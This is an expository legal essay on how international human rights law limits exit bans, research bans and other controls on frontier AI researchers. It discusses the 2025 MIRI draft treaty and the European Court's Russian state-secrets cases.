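# Human rights limits on restricting the movement and work of AI researchers

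## The people who hold AI know-how and the controls proposed for them

International human rights law protects a person's freedom to leave any country, choose an occupation and do scientific research. Governments may restrict these freedoms only for certain reasons and to a limited extent. These limits on governments matter for artificial intelligence because some proposals to halt or control frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) would apply to people as well as machines. Chips are expensive and inspectors can count them, but a researcher who has trained a frontier system can leave the country remembering much of the method.

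### Knowledge that stays with people

Know-how here means what a person can explain about building frontier AI or do to help build it, whether it is written in a document or held in memory and skill. Much of it is easy to write down, such as code, settings and recipes for preparing data. The rest, called tacit knowledge, is hard to write down, and people learn it mainly by working together.

Suppose that five weeks into a large training run, the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data) suddenly jumps. The person in charge has to decide quickly whether to let the run continue, go back to yesterday's saved copy and skip a stretch of data, or stop thousands of chips and look for a faulty one. A paper may mention that the team saw such jumps and went back to a saved copy, but it will not contain the lead's sense, built up over many earlier runs, of which jumps go away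 on their own and which mean that something has been wrong for days.

Researchers who try to reproduce AI papers automatically have run into the same gap. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) defines tacit knowledge as the decisions that nobody can settle from the paper alone, and sorts them by where the answer can be found. Some answers are in the code of neighbouring papers, and others are conventions visible only across a whole community's implementations. The training lead's judgment belongs to a further group, which a person can settle only by running the code and watching the results, for instance by judging from the training logs whether an implementation is correct. In physics, *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026) similarly reports that experienced detector builders never publish much of what they learned from commissioning, calibration trouble and failures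 in operation, so an AI system trained on the literature resembles a very well-read newcomer.

Scholars disagree about how firmly this knowledge is tied to the people who hold it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) starts from that idea but argues that language models can learn from experts' decisions and put the underlying knowledge into words. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports 2026 work by Collins and Thorne, who hold that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by drawing on knowledge formed in the talk of small, closed expert groups, and that language models cannot currently reach this knowledge. The two positions concern different kinds of expertise and could both be right. Better tools may also make it easier to write down knowledge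 that is hard to write down now.

A government that wants to contain know-how can lock up files and punish people who leak them. But tacit knowledge mostly gets out when someone moves to a new place and does the same work there, perhaps without disclosing a single document. Controls on the person appeal to governments because they can restrict that movement and work.

### The range of controls

Such controls run, roughly from mild to severe, as follows:

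1. A secrecy duty. The researcher may work and travel anywhere but may not disclose certain information.
2. A waiting period before a new job. Where a statute imposes it on former officials or secret-holders, it is a cooling-off period; where it is a contract term that bars a former employee from working for rivals for a time, it is a non-compete.
3. A ban on certain employers, such as every company based in a particular country.
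4. A ban on a research topic. Changing employers does not help, and the ban may extend to unpaid work at home.
5. Exit permission, a rule that a person must obtain official approval before each trip abroad.
6. An exit ban, an order or rule that stops the person from leaving at all.
7. A ban on contact with foreigners, which intrudes on conversation and friendship even inside the person's own country.

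The order is only a guide. Skills in this field become outdated quickly, so a three-year waiting period could harm a researcher more than a three-month exit ban. Much also depends on whether an official has reviewed the individual case or a blanket restriction covers everyone in a category. Courts and treaty bodies apply a limitation test to each of these controls, examining its legal basis, aim, suitability, necessity and proportionality.

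### The 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed proposal to compare with this list is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI regards artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, as a likely cause of human extinction. The proposal sets out fifteen treaty articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. It appeared again in July 2026, in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

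Most of the draft concerns hardware. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The draft also covers research because better algorithms would make these thresholds less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and so would no longer need approval. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be enough to train it. Scher and colleagues say that they dislike restricting research but see no way to avoid it.

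Article VIII therefore defines a class of restricted research. It covers training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems or dramatically cut the computation they need, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, is not restricted. A technical body set up under the agreement would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Controlled research may continue, but the state must monitor it and let the body review it. Prohibited research must stop, and each state must prevent "any entity within its jurisdiction" from doing it. The draft also bars states from supporting prohibited research, and its examples of support include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. To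 comply, a government would have to restrain professors, journals and employers on its territory.

Of the controls listed above, this is a ban on research topics with a secrecy duty attached. The technical body could redraw the boundary between controlled and prohibited work as conditions change, subject to a veto by the agreement's executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. A researcher could ask the body where the boundary lies, but words like "significantly" and "dramatically" give the body much discretion. A researcher who guesses wrong could face serious penalties, since Article IX requires them to be strong enough to deter violations. The commentary cites the fines and imprisonment in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and a footnote suggests that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

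Article IX also covers how to check that the research has stopped. Its suggested mechanisms include interviews with people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and monitoring of researchers' employment status. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home state could sit in to guard against misconduct. The article has no clause on whether a researcher may refuse.

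Scher and colleagues argue that these controls are feasible because the group is small. They counted the contributors whom six developers credited on their models, including 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and the total was 2,708. Allowing for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish no usable figures, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They think only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, and cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that the number of people he would trust with a very large computing budget was "sub-150".

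These figures are imprecise. A list of contributors includes people with minor roles and omits those who left before the launch, who may know just as much. Luan's figure is one executive's view of whom he would trust to do the job, a narrower group than those who could learn to do it. Broader groups are much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the top AI conferences and around a million working for the relevant hardware companies. The choice of group matters legally because an authority can examine 150 people individually, but with 70,000 it would almost certainly resort to a blanket restriction.

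The draft's research and enforcement articles do not ban researchers from leaving the country, require them to get permission to leave, or bar them from particular employers. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, which covers all fifteen articles, lists no such restrictions either. The state would monitor where researchers work but would not choose their employers, although the authors acknowledge that the research ban itself may leave some experts unemployed. They cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which used money and contacts to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

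Several provisions concern movement, and the most important protect it. Under Article X, governments may not retaliate against whistleblowers by cancelling visas or restricting their movement, and must offer them asylum and safe-conduct travel documents. The commentary cites a 1992 US law that gave up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. But officials could inspect people leaving a suspected site in the hours before a challenge inspection. Article XII also lists visa bans, which keep people out of a country but do not stop them from leaving one, among the measures to try before sabotage or military force.

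In an appendix, Scher and colleagues list steps that governments could take now, including better international coordination on controls to keep chips, research and "tacit knowledge" from groups of concern. They do not explain how this would work. A former training lead, out of work because of the agreement, might accept a post in a country that never joined it. The draft would let other states put pressure on that country, but it has no rule on whether the researcher may leave to take the job. A worried government might well impose its own exit ban. Scher and colleagues count the tracking of researchers among the elements that a state could abuse, but they judge an unrestrained race to be the greater danger to freedom.

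### Which treaties bind whom

Three treaties would then be relevant. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR, 1966) protects the right to leave any country. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR, 1966) protects work in Article 6 and scientific freedom in Article 15. Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of movement and the right to leave, but only members of the Council of Europe can join it.

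| State | ICCPR | Individual complaints under the ICCPR | ICESCR | Protocol No. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Party since 1992 | No | Signature only (1977) | Not eligible |
| China | Signature only (1998) | No | Party since 2001 | Not eligible |
| Israel | Party; ratification in 1991 | No | Party | Not eligible |
| United Kingdom | Party since 1976 | No | Party | Signature only (1963) |

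The ICCPR dates come from the entry *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, as it stood in July 2026. For the ICESCR, the CECC, a US commission that monitors human rights in China, dates the Chinese ratification to 27 March 2001, and the Encyclopedia.com entry *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* gives the American signature. Neither covenant fully binds both of the states that would lead the coalition. The United States has accepted a treaty duty to let people leave but no ICESCR duties on work or science, while China has accepted the ICESCR duties but not the duty to let people leave. China's signature of the ICCPR has some legal effect, since a signatory should not defeat a treaty's purpose, but as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, a government that has not ratified is not fully bound. The ICCPR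 does extend to Hong Kong and Macao.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain had still not ratified *Protocol No. 4 to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* in August 2026, according to Treaty Database. A minister told Parliament that the government had not ratified it because the extent of its obligation on the right of entry was unclear (Hansard, 2003). He did not mention the right to leave. A London researcher under an exit ban could still invoke Article 12 of the ICCPR as a standard, but could not bring a Protocol No. 4 claim to the European Court of Human Rights. The researcher would have to rely on another right there, such as respect for private life.

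Enforcement is weaker than the list of ratifications suggests. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the ICCPR, reviews governments' periodic reports and publishes interpretations of treaty rights, called general comments. These carry authority but don't bind states as a judgment would. The Committee can also consider complaints from individuals, but only against states that have joined a separate Optional Protocol. Treaty Database's *Optional Protocol to the International Convenant on Civil and Political Rights* lists Canada, France, Germany and South Korea, but none of the four states in the table. A researcher in Toronto or Paris can therefore bring a complaint to the Committee, while one in San Francisco or Beijing cannot. The Committee considers written submissions in closed meetings and sends its views to both sides, but it cannot fine a government or order a border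 guard to let someone through. States can also withdraw from the protocol, as Belarus did in November 2022.

The European Court has more power because its judgments bind the state concerned, it can award compensation, and a committee of the member governments supervises compliance. It cannot itself strike down a national law, however. For most frontier AI researchers, the first real remedy would be in their own country's courts. US courts would decide mainly on constitutional grounds, because the Senate consented to the ICCPR with a declaration that its rights are not self-executing. A researcher therefore could not challenge an exit ban in those courts under Article 12 alone.

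## How human rights law tests a restriction

If a government stopped a researcher from leaving at the airport, a court in Paris and the UN Human Rights Committee in Geneva would ask it broadly similar questions. The Committee's questions come from Article 12(3) of the ICCPR, which allows a state to restrict the right to leave only if the restriction is based in law, necessary to protect one of a few listed interests, and consistent with the other rights in the treaty. The Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) breaks these conditions into the steps of the limitation test. The government must justify the restriction at every step, or it is unlawful.

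### The steps, applied to a traveller with measles

Suppose a woman develops a measles rash on Monday, a laboratory confirms the diagnosis on Tuesday, and she is booked on an international flight on Wednesday. People with measles can infect others until about four days after the rash appears, so a health officer orders her not to board any international flight before Saturday.

The officer needs a law that sets out precise criteria for such an order and does not give officials "unfettered discretion". A statute that lets health officers stop passengers with confirmed measles for as long as they are infectious would meet this requirement. If the statute covered "any person whose travel is undesirable", the order would fail, even though this woman is infectious.

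The order also needs a legitimate aim. Article 12(3) lists the permitted aims: national security, public order, public health or morals, and the rights and freedoms of others. A state cannot add to the list. Containing measles plainly serves public health, but the order would lack a legitimate aim if an officer used the diagnosis as a pretext to keep a critic of the government away from a conference.

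The next test is suitability, which means the measure must be able to protect the interest in question. Measles spreads through shared air, so keeping the woman off a full aircraft protects the other passengers, but stopping her from driving alone across a land border would protect almost nobody.

To pass the necessity step, the order must be the least intrusive measure that might achieve the result. Asking her to wear a mask would intrude less but be unreliable over a long flight. A ban on leaving the country by any route would intrude more than a ban on flying and add little protection. Much of the argument in real cases is about this step, because a lawyer can usually think of a gentler measure that works slightly less well. General Comment 27 does not specify how much protection a government must give up to use a gentler measure.

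Even the least restrictive measure that works can do too much harm. In United Nations General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly, the Committee describes proportionality as weighing the harm to the right against the benefit to the protected interest. If the harm is greater, the state may not impose the restriction. In the measles case, a three-day delay does the woman little harm compared with the benefit of protecting babies on board who are too young for the vaccine. The harm is much greater if she is flying to see her dying father, and the officer might then have to help her find another way to travel.

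The officer must give reasons, and any proceedings must be quick. If an order expires within days, a telephone hearing the same afternoon might help, but a hearing in two weeks would come too late. The officer must also apply the law without discrimination. If airport staff test only passengers from one ethnic group, the practice violates the ICCPR even if the test is medically sound.

Finally, a restriction must not impair the essence of the right, and the Committee adds that states must not reverse the relation between norm and exception. The norm is that people may leave without explaining why or for how long, with an exception when the state can prove a reason to stop someone. The measles order respects this because the woman needs nobody's permission to leave from Saturday. If the government instead made every resident obtain a health certificate before every trip, with no end date,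 leaving freely would become the exception because travellers would have to prove that they were harmless.

The essence of a right is harder to define. *Essence of International Human Rights* notes that legal scholars also call it the "minimum core" or "absolute core". A three-day delay clearly preserves the essence of the right to leave a country, and a lifelong exit ban probably destroys it, but General Comment 27 does not specify the point between them at which a restriction goes too far.

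### State secrets and military zones

In the Committee's examples, a state fails the test if it prevents someone from leaving the country "merely on the ground that he or she is the holder of 'State secrets'", but can pass if it closes a military zone on national security grounds.

The Committee does not explain the difference, but the steps suggest an explanation. Closing a zone keeps people out of one place, while an exit ban takes away the whole right to leave. If the ban's only basis is that the person holds secrets, the state has not assessed what she knows, whether it is still sensitive or whether she is likely to disclose it. The word "merely" leaves room for a ban based on stronger evidence, such as proof that she has agreed to sell a particular design.

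The Committee has criticised real laws on the same basis. According to *Movement*, a compilation of findings by UN treaty bodies, it objected to exit visa rules for secret-holders in Belarus's draft laws (1992) and to Ukraine's refusal to give them passports (1995). In 1998 it criticised Lithuania's restrictions on people who, because of their jobs, "may have information" relating to state secrets. An exit ban on everyone credited on a frontier model would resemble the Lithuanian rule, since it would restrict people based on what their jobs suggest they know. The European Court of Human Rights has since ruled against Russia in cases about secret-holders.

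General Comment 37 treats blanket restrictions on assemblies as "presumptively disproportionate". The Committee has not formally extended that presumption to travel. But General Comment 27 already requires necessity and proportionality "in any individual case", so a travel ban on a whole profession would be hard to justify.

### What counts as national security

A government that restricted AI researchers would probably cite national security. The most widely used account of that ground is the *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1984), which came out of a meeting of 31 experts in international law in Siracusa, Sicily. The American Association for the International Commission of Jurists organised the meeting because governments were using claims of emergency and threats to national security to suppress rights. The UN Economic and Social Council issued the principles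 as a document in 1985.

Under the Siracusa Principles, a state may invoke national security only to defend the country's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force. Local or isolated threats to law and order do not qualify. A state may not use national security as a pretext for vague or arbitrary limits, and may invoke it only where people have adequate safeguards and effective remedies against abuse.

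The Principles are not a treaty. The participants believed that they were largely stating existing law, but their own belief is weak evidence. The Committee's General Comment 37 is better evidence of the Principles' influence, because it cites them and adopts nearly the same definition, requiring a "credible" threat or use of force.

This definition covers some worries about AI better than others. A government might meet it by showing that a researcher's know-how would help a hostile army to attack. A wish to keep a commercial lead over foreign companies would not qualify. An accident in which developers lose control of a system fits less clearly, because it need not involve an enemy using or threatening force. Article 12(3) of the ICCPR does not list public safety as a ground for restriction, although Protocol No. 4 does. Under the ICCPR, the government might therefore have a stronger case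 if it relied on the rights of others, especially their right to life.

### The general welfare clause in the ICESCR

The ICESCR, which protects work and scientific freedom, has a different limitation clause. Article 4 allows only limits that are determined by law, compatible with the nature of the rights, and imposed "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society". It does not mention national security. This matters particularly for China, which has ratified the ICESCR but not the ICCPR.

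The drafters deliberately kept the list short, but it is less clear that they meant to exclude security. The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Summary Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Sixth Meeting* (1951) covers the main debate. Eleanor Roosevelt, for the United States, had proposed a clause that listed the rights of others, morality, the prevention of public disorder and the general welfare, but not national security. A Uruguayan amendment, adopted by six votes to two with ten abstentions, cut the list to the general welfare alone. René Cassin of France complained that nobody could assess the effects of such improvised wording. The United Nations' *Annotations on the text of the draft International Covenants on Human Rights* (1955) report that some delegates wanted morality and public order in the clause. Others replied that these concerns were more relevant to civil and political rights,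 and that "public order" was open to broad interpretation.

The UN Commission on Human Rights' *The Limburg Principles on the Implementation of the International Covenant* (1987), which 29 experts agreed at Maastricht in 1986, supports a strict reading of Article 4's omission of national security. Under the Principles, states have no implied power to add limits that the law does not specifically provide. The Principles discuss national security only under Article 8, on trade unions, where the ICESCR does name it. That the drafters named it there suggests they meant to leave it out of Article 4.

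But the same experts defined the general welfare as "the well-being of the people as a whole", and preventing an attack or a deadly accident surely serves that. On this wider reading, a government can cite security if it shows that the restriction benefits the population and not just the state. This reading is easier to defend, since a clause about the people's welfare could hardly exclude protecting their lives. A ban on dangerous AI research might then have a legitimate aim under Article 4, though a ban meant to keep the country ahead of a rival would be harder to justify.

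Article 4 also lacks the word "necessary". The committee that oversees the ICESCR largely filled this gap in its 2000 comment on the right to health, which requires limits to be proportional and calls for the least restrictive option. So in practice, the two covenants differ more in the aims they accept than in the rest of the test.

### Rights that allow no limits

Some rights cannot be balanced in this way. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) allows no exceptions to the right to hold opinions, including scientific ones. A government may not punish a researcher for believing that superintelligence would be safe or that someone ought to build it. It can restrict what she publishes if the restriction passes the limitation test, although under General Comment 34 secrecy laws should not generally cover "scientific progress". The absolute protection for opinions would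 help her little against an exit ban, because practical skill is not an opinion.

The bans on torture and slavery are also absolute. However high the stakes, a government could not torture a researcher to find out whom she had taught, or hold her in servitude at a state laboratory.

### How far judges should defer

The limitation test depends on someone being able to check the government's evidence. This is difficult when the threat is secret, and international bodies disagree about how much to accept without checking.

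The European Court allows national authorities a margin of appreciation, which is some room to judge what a situation requires, subject to the Court's review. The margin varies with the subject and is often wide for national security. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), a carpenter had lost a temporary job at a naval museum beside a restricted base after a security check whose contents he was not allowed to see. The Court accepted that Sweden had a wide margin in choosing how to protect its security and found no violation of his right to respect for private life. Ten years later, the Swedish government conceded that it had never had grounds to consider him a security risk and paid him compensation.

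In General Comment 34, the Human Rights Committee rejects the margin of appreciation, at least for freedom of expression. It decides for itself whether a restriction was necessary, and the state must show "in specific fashion" what the threat is. On movement, it told Sudan in 1998 that people under travel restrictions should have prompt judicial review in all cases, including those involving national security.

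The Committee on Human Rights in Times of Emergency's *Interim Report* (2020) for the International Law Association acknowledges that a genuine emergency may justify wider discretion for governments, but that governments can also abuse claims of emergency. Those who favour deference point out that intelligence services know things judges do not, and that an open hearing could expose their sources. They add that a judge who wrongly lets someone leave may be unable to undo the harm. Critics reply that the government seeking the restriction also chooses which evidence the judge sees. Leander's case supports the critics, because the Court deferred to an assessment that the government later abandoned.

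Some courts have tried to test secret evidence without publishing it. In *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), about a Sikh activist whom Britain wanted to deport, the European Court held that a claim of national security does not free officials from effective control by domestic courts. It pointed to a Canadian procedure in which a security-cleared lawyer could challenge the secret evidence. Britain introduced a similar system of special advocates the following year. Its main weakness is that the advocate generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the person concerned. This could be serious in an AI case, where the researcher may be the only person involved who could explain that the supposedly secret method had already been published.

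Judges can also defer on some questions but not others. A court has little basis for second-guessing an intelligence assessment that a foreign laboratory is recruiting people to build a dangerous system. It is much better placed to ask whether the restricted researcher worked on the relevant method, how long ago, and why a duty not to disclose it would be insufficient.

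## The right to leave for people who know state secrets: the European judgments

Between 2006 and 2018, the European Court of Human Rights decided three cases about Russians who could not go abroad because their former jobs had given them access to state secrets. Russia lost all three. These cases are the closest European precedents for an exit ban on AI researchers, because the lead applicants had worked with rockets or air defence weapons and still had that knowledge when they left. The Court applied Article 2 of Protocol No. 4, which closely follows Article 12 of the ICCPR, so the limitation test is almost the same.

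### The applicants

Under a 1996 Russian law, the state could stop someone from leaving the country for up to five years after they last saw top-secret information, if they had signed a contract accepting this. A government commission could extend the period to ten years.

In 1977 Arkadiy Bartik, the applicant in the European Court of Human Rights case *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), joined a state agency that designed rockets and space equipment. In 1989 he signed a document in which he promised not to contact foreigners without permission and was informed that he could not freely travel abroad. He signed a new undertaking in 1994 that contained nothing about travel. He resigned in August 1996, after handing in his classified notebooks. A few months later his father, who lived in Germany, fell ill, and Bartik applied for the passport that Russians need for most foreign trips.

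The passport office refused Bartik a passport in a single sentence, citing the statute and a recommendation from the agency where he had worked. Bartik told the courts that he had seen almost nothing classified since 1989. The Moscow City Court considered only whether the material was still secret. It sent enquiries about some of the documents, received no answer, and relied on testimony from the agency's head of security that nothing had changed. The ban expired in August 2001. By then Bartik had been unable to travel abroad for 24 years, since his first day at the agency. He got his passport that October and later settled in the United States.

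Sergey Soltysyak was an army officer at Baikonur, the launch site that Russia rents in Kazakhstan, and knew the parameters and results of secret rocket tests. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), he signed a standard contract in 1999 accepting temporary limits on his rights, and received a 20% pay rise for his access to secrets. When he retired in 2004, officials destroyed his service travel document and then refused him a new passport until August 2009. His father and brother lived in Kyiv, and other relatives lived in Latvia. He could enter Ukraine with his internal identity card, but he needed a passport for nearly every country outside the former Soviet Union. The law allowed the ban to last five years from his last access to secret information, which was in December 2003, so the Court found no legal basis for the ban after December 2008.

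In *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights joined the complaints of ten people. Gennadiy Berkovich had worked for an air defence design bureau, which sent him to France, China and Greece between 1993 and 2004. When he left, the bureau kept his passport, and he could not travel abroad until 2009. The other nine had served in the army or the Federal Security Service (FSB). One of them, an investigator, could not leave the country because he had read a top-secret file about a theft of property inside Russia.

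Igor Boldyrev was the only son of retired and disabled parents in Tallinn, Estonia. During his army service he visited them more than ten times, each time telling his superior the purpose, dates and means of transport. After he left the army in 2007, the authorities refused him a passport. He submitted medical certificates, but the Moscow City Court held that his parents' poor health was "of no legal significance". His mother died in November 2009. He applied again to attend her funeral, but nobody replied. He received a passport in 2012.

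### Why the bans failed the test

In each case the Court accepted that Russian law provided for a ban and that national security was a legitimate aim. Russia lost on the later steps, above all on suitability. The Court set out its argument in *Bartik* and repeated it in the other two judgments:

1. A restriction on leaving must be capable of protecting the interest that the state cites.
2. The Soviet state could keep secrets inside the country because it combined a travel ban with censorship of letters and a ban on unsupervised contact with foreigners.
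3. Russia had since given up the censorship and the ban on contact.
4. A person who knows a secret can therefore pass it on without going abroad or even meeting anyone.
5. A ban on private travel therefore no longer protects the secret.

The ban stopped Bartik from visiting his father but left him free to write to Germany or meet a German visitor in Moscow.

Travel may still add to the risk, even if a secret can also leave by post, because a foreign intelligence service may find it easier to question, pay or threaten a retired engineer in its own capital than in Moscow. The Court put the burden of proof on Russia, which never showed how the ban helped. On a narrow reading, another government could still win with better evidence. A broader reading is that no such ban can work in a democracy, because a democracy does not control its citizens' letters and conversations. The Court's phrase "in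 a contemporary democratic society" in *Bartik* supports the broader reading, but the Court has not had to choose between the two.

The argument also implies, awkwardly, that by bringing back censorship a government would make its exit ban more effective, and so more suitable. To be lawful, the ban would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and the government would also have to justify the censorship.

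The Court's other main criticism was that nobody had examined the individual case. Russian judges checked whether the information was still secret and whether officials had followed the procedure, but not whether a particular trip was risky or whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. Boldyrev had only had to report his plans for visits during his service, which shows that a less restrictive measure was available. In *Soltysyak*, the Court went further and found that a ban of this length had "undermined the essence" of the right to leave. General Comment 27 doesn't define when a restriction goes that far, but the judgment provides at least one example.

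Finally, the Court compared Russia with the other members of the Council of Europe. The founding members had never stopped their nationals from making private trips abroad. Countries such as Estonia, Hungary and Poland had inherited bans on foreign travel by people who knew state secrets from communist rule, and repealed them as they became democracies. Azerbaijan repealed its ban in December 2005, which left Russia as the only one of the 47 member states with such a ban. The Court therefore required a "particularly compelling justification" from Russia.

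A European government that acted alone in banning AI researchers from leaving would face the same demand. If thirty governments adopted the ban together under an international agreement, they could argue that a new common standard had replaced the old one. That would weaken the comparison with other states, but the ban would still not stop researchers from emailing secrets abroad.

### Russia's defences

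Russia argued that people who knew state secrets would be in danger abroad, where it could not easily protect them. In Soltysyak's case, it suggested that foreign intelligence services or terrorists might obtain what he knew. The European Court of Human Rights called the idea that they would abduct him "mere conjecture" because no official had assessed the risk to him in particular.

When Russia repeated the safety argument in *Berkovich*, the Court found it "disingenuous". By that argument, the applicants should have been in most danger while they were still working and their knowledge was fresh, yet Russia let them travel then. Berkovich went abroad on business, and two others took foreign holidays. Even after one officer retired, the defence ministry objected only to private trips, not to official missions. Russia did not explain why a person could safely go to Athens for a meeting but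 not for a beach holiday.

A state would have a similar problem if it stopped an AI company's staff from going on holiday abroad after the company had sent them to conferences abroad. But a government could offer a better explanation than Russia did for restricting people after they leave their jobs. Current employees have a salary and a career to lose, and colleagues may notice if they start to behave strangely, whereas someone who has just resigned is free to join a foreign rival. That explanation does not justify stopping a two-week visit to a parent, though, because it concerns future employment.

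Russia's main defence was that the applicants had consented. They had chosen jobs with access to secrets, signed contracts that allowed travel restrictions, and accepted extra pay. Russia compared them to a defendant in an Italian murder case who had waived some of her procedural rights. It also used the contract to distinguish Soltysyak from Bartik, a civilian who had not signed one.

In *Berkovich*, the European Court of Human Rights rejected the supposed waiver for several reasons. The contracts were standard forms and the applicants could not keep their jobs without a security clearance, so they had no influence over the terms. The extra pay was for the responsibility of handling secrets, and it stopped when the job ended, just as the travel ban began to matter most. Nobody compensated the applicants for the years they could not leave. The Court concluded that the waiver was "neither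 unambiguous nor fully consensual". It added that even a valid waiver would not have changed its finding that the ban was unrelated to its aim.

A frontier AI company, perhaps under government pressure, could put a similar clause into its employment contracts. A junior engineer who signed the standard form would be in much the same position as the Russian officers. A senior researcher with more bargaining power might negotiate the clause through her own lawyer, agree to a fixed period of one year, and receive full salary until it ends. Her consent would be much harder to dismiss. But if she can send the same information abroad without leaving the country, the clause still doesn't protect it, and on the Court's reasoning her consent would not justify the restriction.

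Military status did not justify Russia's restriction either. Some articles of the European Convention treat soldiers differently, but Protocol No. 4 gives the right to leave to "everyone". The Court accepted that a state may sometimes restrict soldiers more than civilians, provided the restriction can achieve its purpose. A government therefore could not avoid these limits by giving AI researchers military rank.

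### What the judgments leave open

A researcher in Paris who led the training of a frontier model might resign and, a month later, want to spend two weeks in Japan. She knows a training method that her company has not published. France, unlike Britain, is a party to Protocol No. 4, and a French statute barring everyone credited on a frontier model from leaving the country would almost certainly violate it, for the same reasons that Russia lost. Several narrower restrictions are harder to judge.

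The European Court did not rule out restricting one person's right to leave if officials gave detailed reasons. In *Bartik* it cited earlier decisions accepting exit restrictions on people who had not done their military service, and on a mentally ill man who had no care arranged at his destination. Each restriction depended on a fact about the person. Russia's Constitutional Court set out a possible test for such restrictions in 2012, when one of the *Berkovich* applicants challenged the law. It held that access to secrets could not be the only ground for a ban. Officials also had to consider what the person knew, how secret it still was, and why they wanted to travel.

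For the Paris researcher, an official could answer all three questions. The method is valuable and recent, but the trip is a holiday. The case for a ban would be stronger if the police had messages in which she agreed to teach the method to a laboratory in Osaka. Even then, the official would have to explain why she could not teach it by video call, and why a court order against disclosure would not be enough. The length of the ban also matters. Russia's bans lasted for years, and the Court did not consider whether a ban of a few weeks during a police investigation would be proportionate. Israel's long restrictions on Mordechai Vanunu, who had disclosed its nuclear secrets, are a fuller test of a ban aimed at one person.

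France might instead let her travel anywhere except one country. Russia told the Court that Dutch soldiers and intelligence officers could not visit certain countries, including Iraq, Iran and Belarus. The Court did not rule on those restrictions, saying only that limits on travel to areas affected by military hostilities might be justified as a precaution and were not comparable to a ban on leaving Russia at all. A peaceful country with a strong AI programme is not such an area, so this remark would not directly help a French government. A ban on one destination intrudes much less than a full exit ban, but it is easy to evade because recruiters from that country could meet her in Tokyo.

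The judgments also concern private trips, not emigration. In 2006 the Court noted that Armenia and Ukraine temporarily restricted permanent emigration by people who had known state secrets, but let them travel privately. Its 2011 judgment added Azerbaijan. The Court neither approved nor condemned these laws. A similar rule would allow the Paris researcher her holiday but stop her from moving to Japan to work. This fits the danger better than a travel ban, since a two-week holiday is too short to build up a foreign training team. But the rule could do her more harm than a travel ban, for example if her husband lives in Osaka. It would also be hard to enforce, because she could leave for a holiday and stay. The right to leave covers emigration as well as short trips, so the government would have to justify the rule under the same limitation test.

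The hardest question is whether the Court's reasoning applies to tacit knowledge. The secrets in these cases were things like launch parameters, classified documents and details of informants, which a person can write in a letter. If the Paris researcher can pass on her judgment about training runs only through long collaboration, keeping her in France might protect it even though she can write and phone abroad freely. The Court did not consider this argument because Russia did not make it. There was a hint of it in Berkovich's case, though, where the Moscow City Court explained that his employer had sent him abroad because the task required him personally and no colleague with less secret knowledge could replace him.

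A government could try to use this argument in an AI case, but it would need evidence. Much AI work already happens on remote computers, and the researcher could watch a foreign company's training run from her flat in Paris and discuss each decision with its staff. To stop that, France would have to control her remote work and her contact with foreigners as well as her travel. That would recreate part of the combination of controls that the Court associated with the Soviet Union. The argument also supports a limit on working abroad much better than it supports a ban on holidays abroad.

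### What Russia did after losing

Russia had promised to end these bans before any of the cases reached Strasbourg. When the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly considered its application for membership in 1996, it recorded Russia's intention to stop restricting secret-holders' travel "with immediate effect", apart from any limits generally accepted in other member states. Russia joined a month later. Its lawyers later argued that it had not implied a full repeal. In 2018 the Court found that Russia had still not kept its promise after 22 years, and that it had also failed in its duty to carry out the *Bartik* and *Soltysyak* judgments.

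Carrying out a judgment means helping the person who won and preventing the same violation from happening to others. Russia did the first. In July 2019 the Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, closed the two older cases as far as the applicants were concerned, in *Resolution CM/ResDH(2019)165*. It moved the wider problem to the *Berkovich* case. Russia then submitted an action plan, circulated as the Committee of Ministers' *Communication from the Russian Federation concerning the case of Berkovich and Others* (2019). Russia had paid the compensation, at most €5,000 each for distress. Boldyrev received nothing because he had not submitted a claim.

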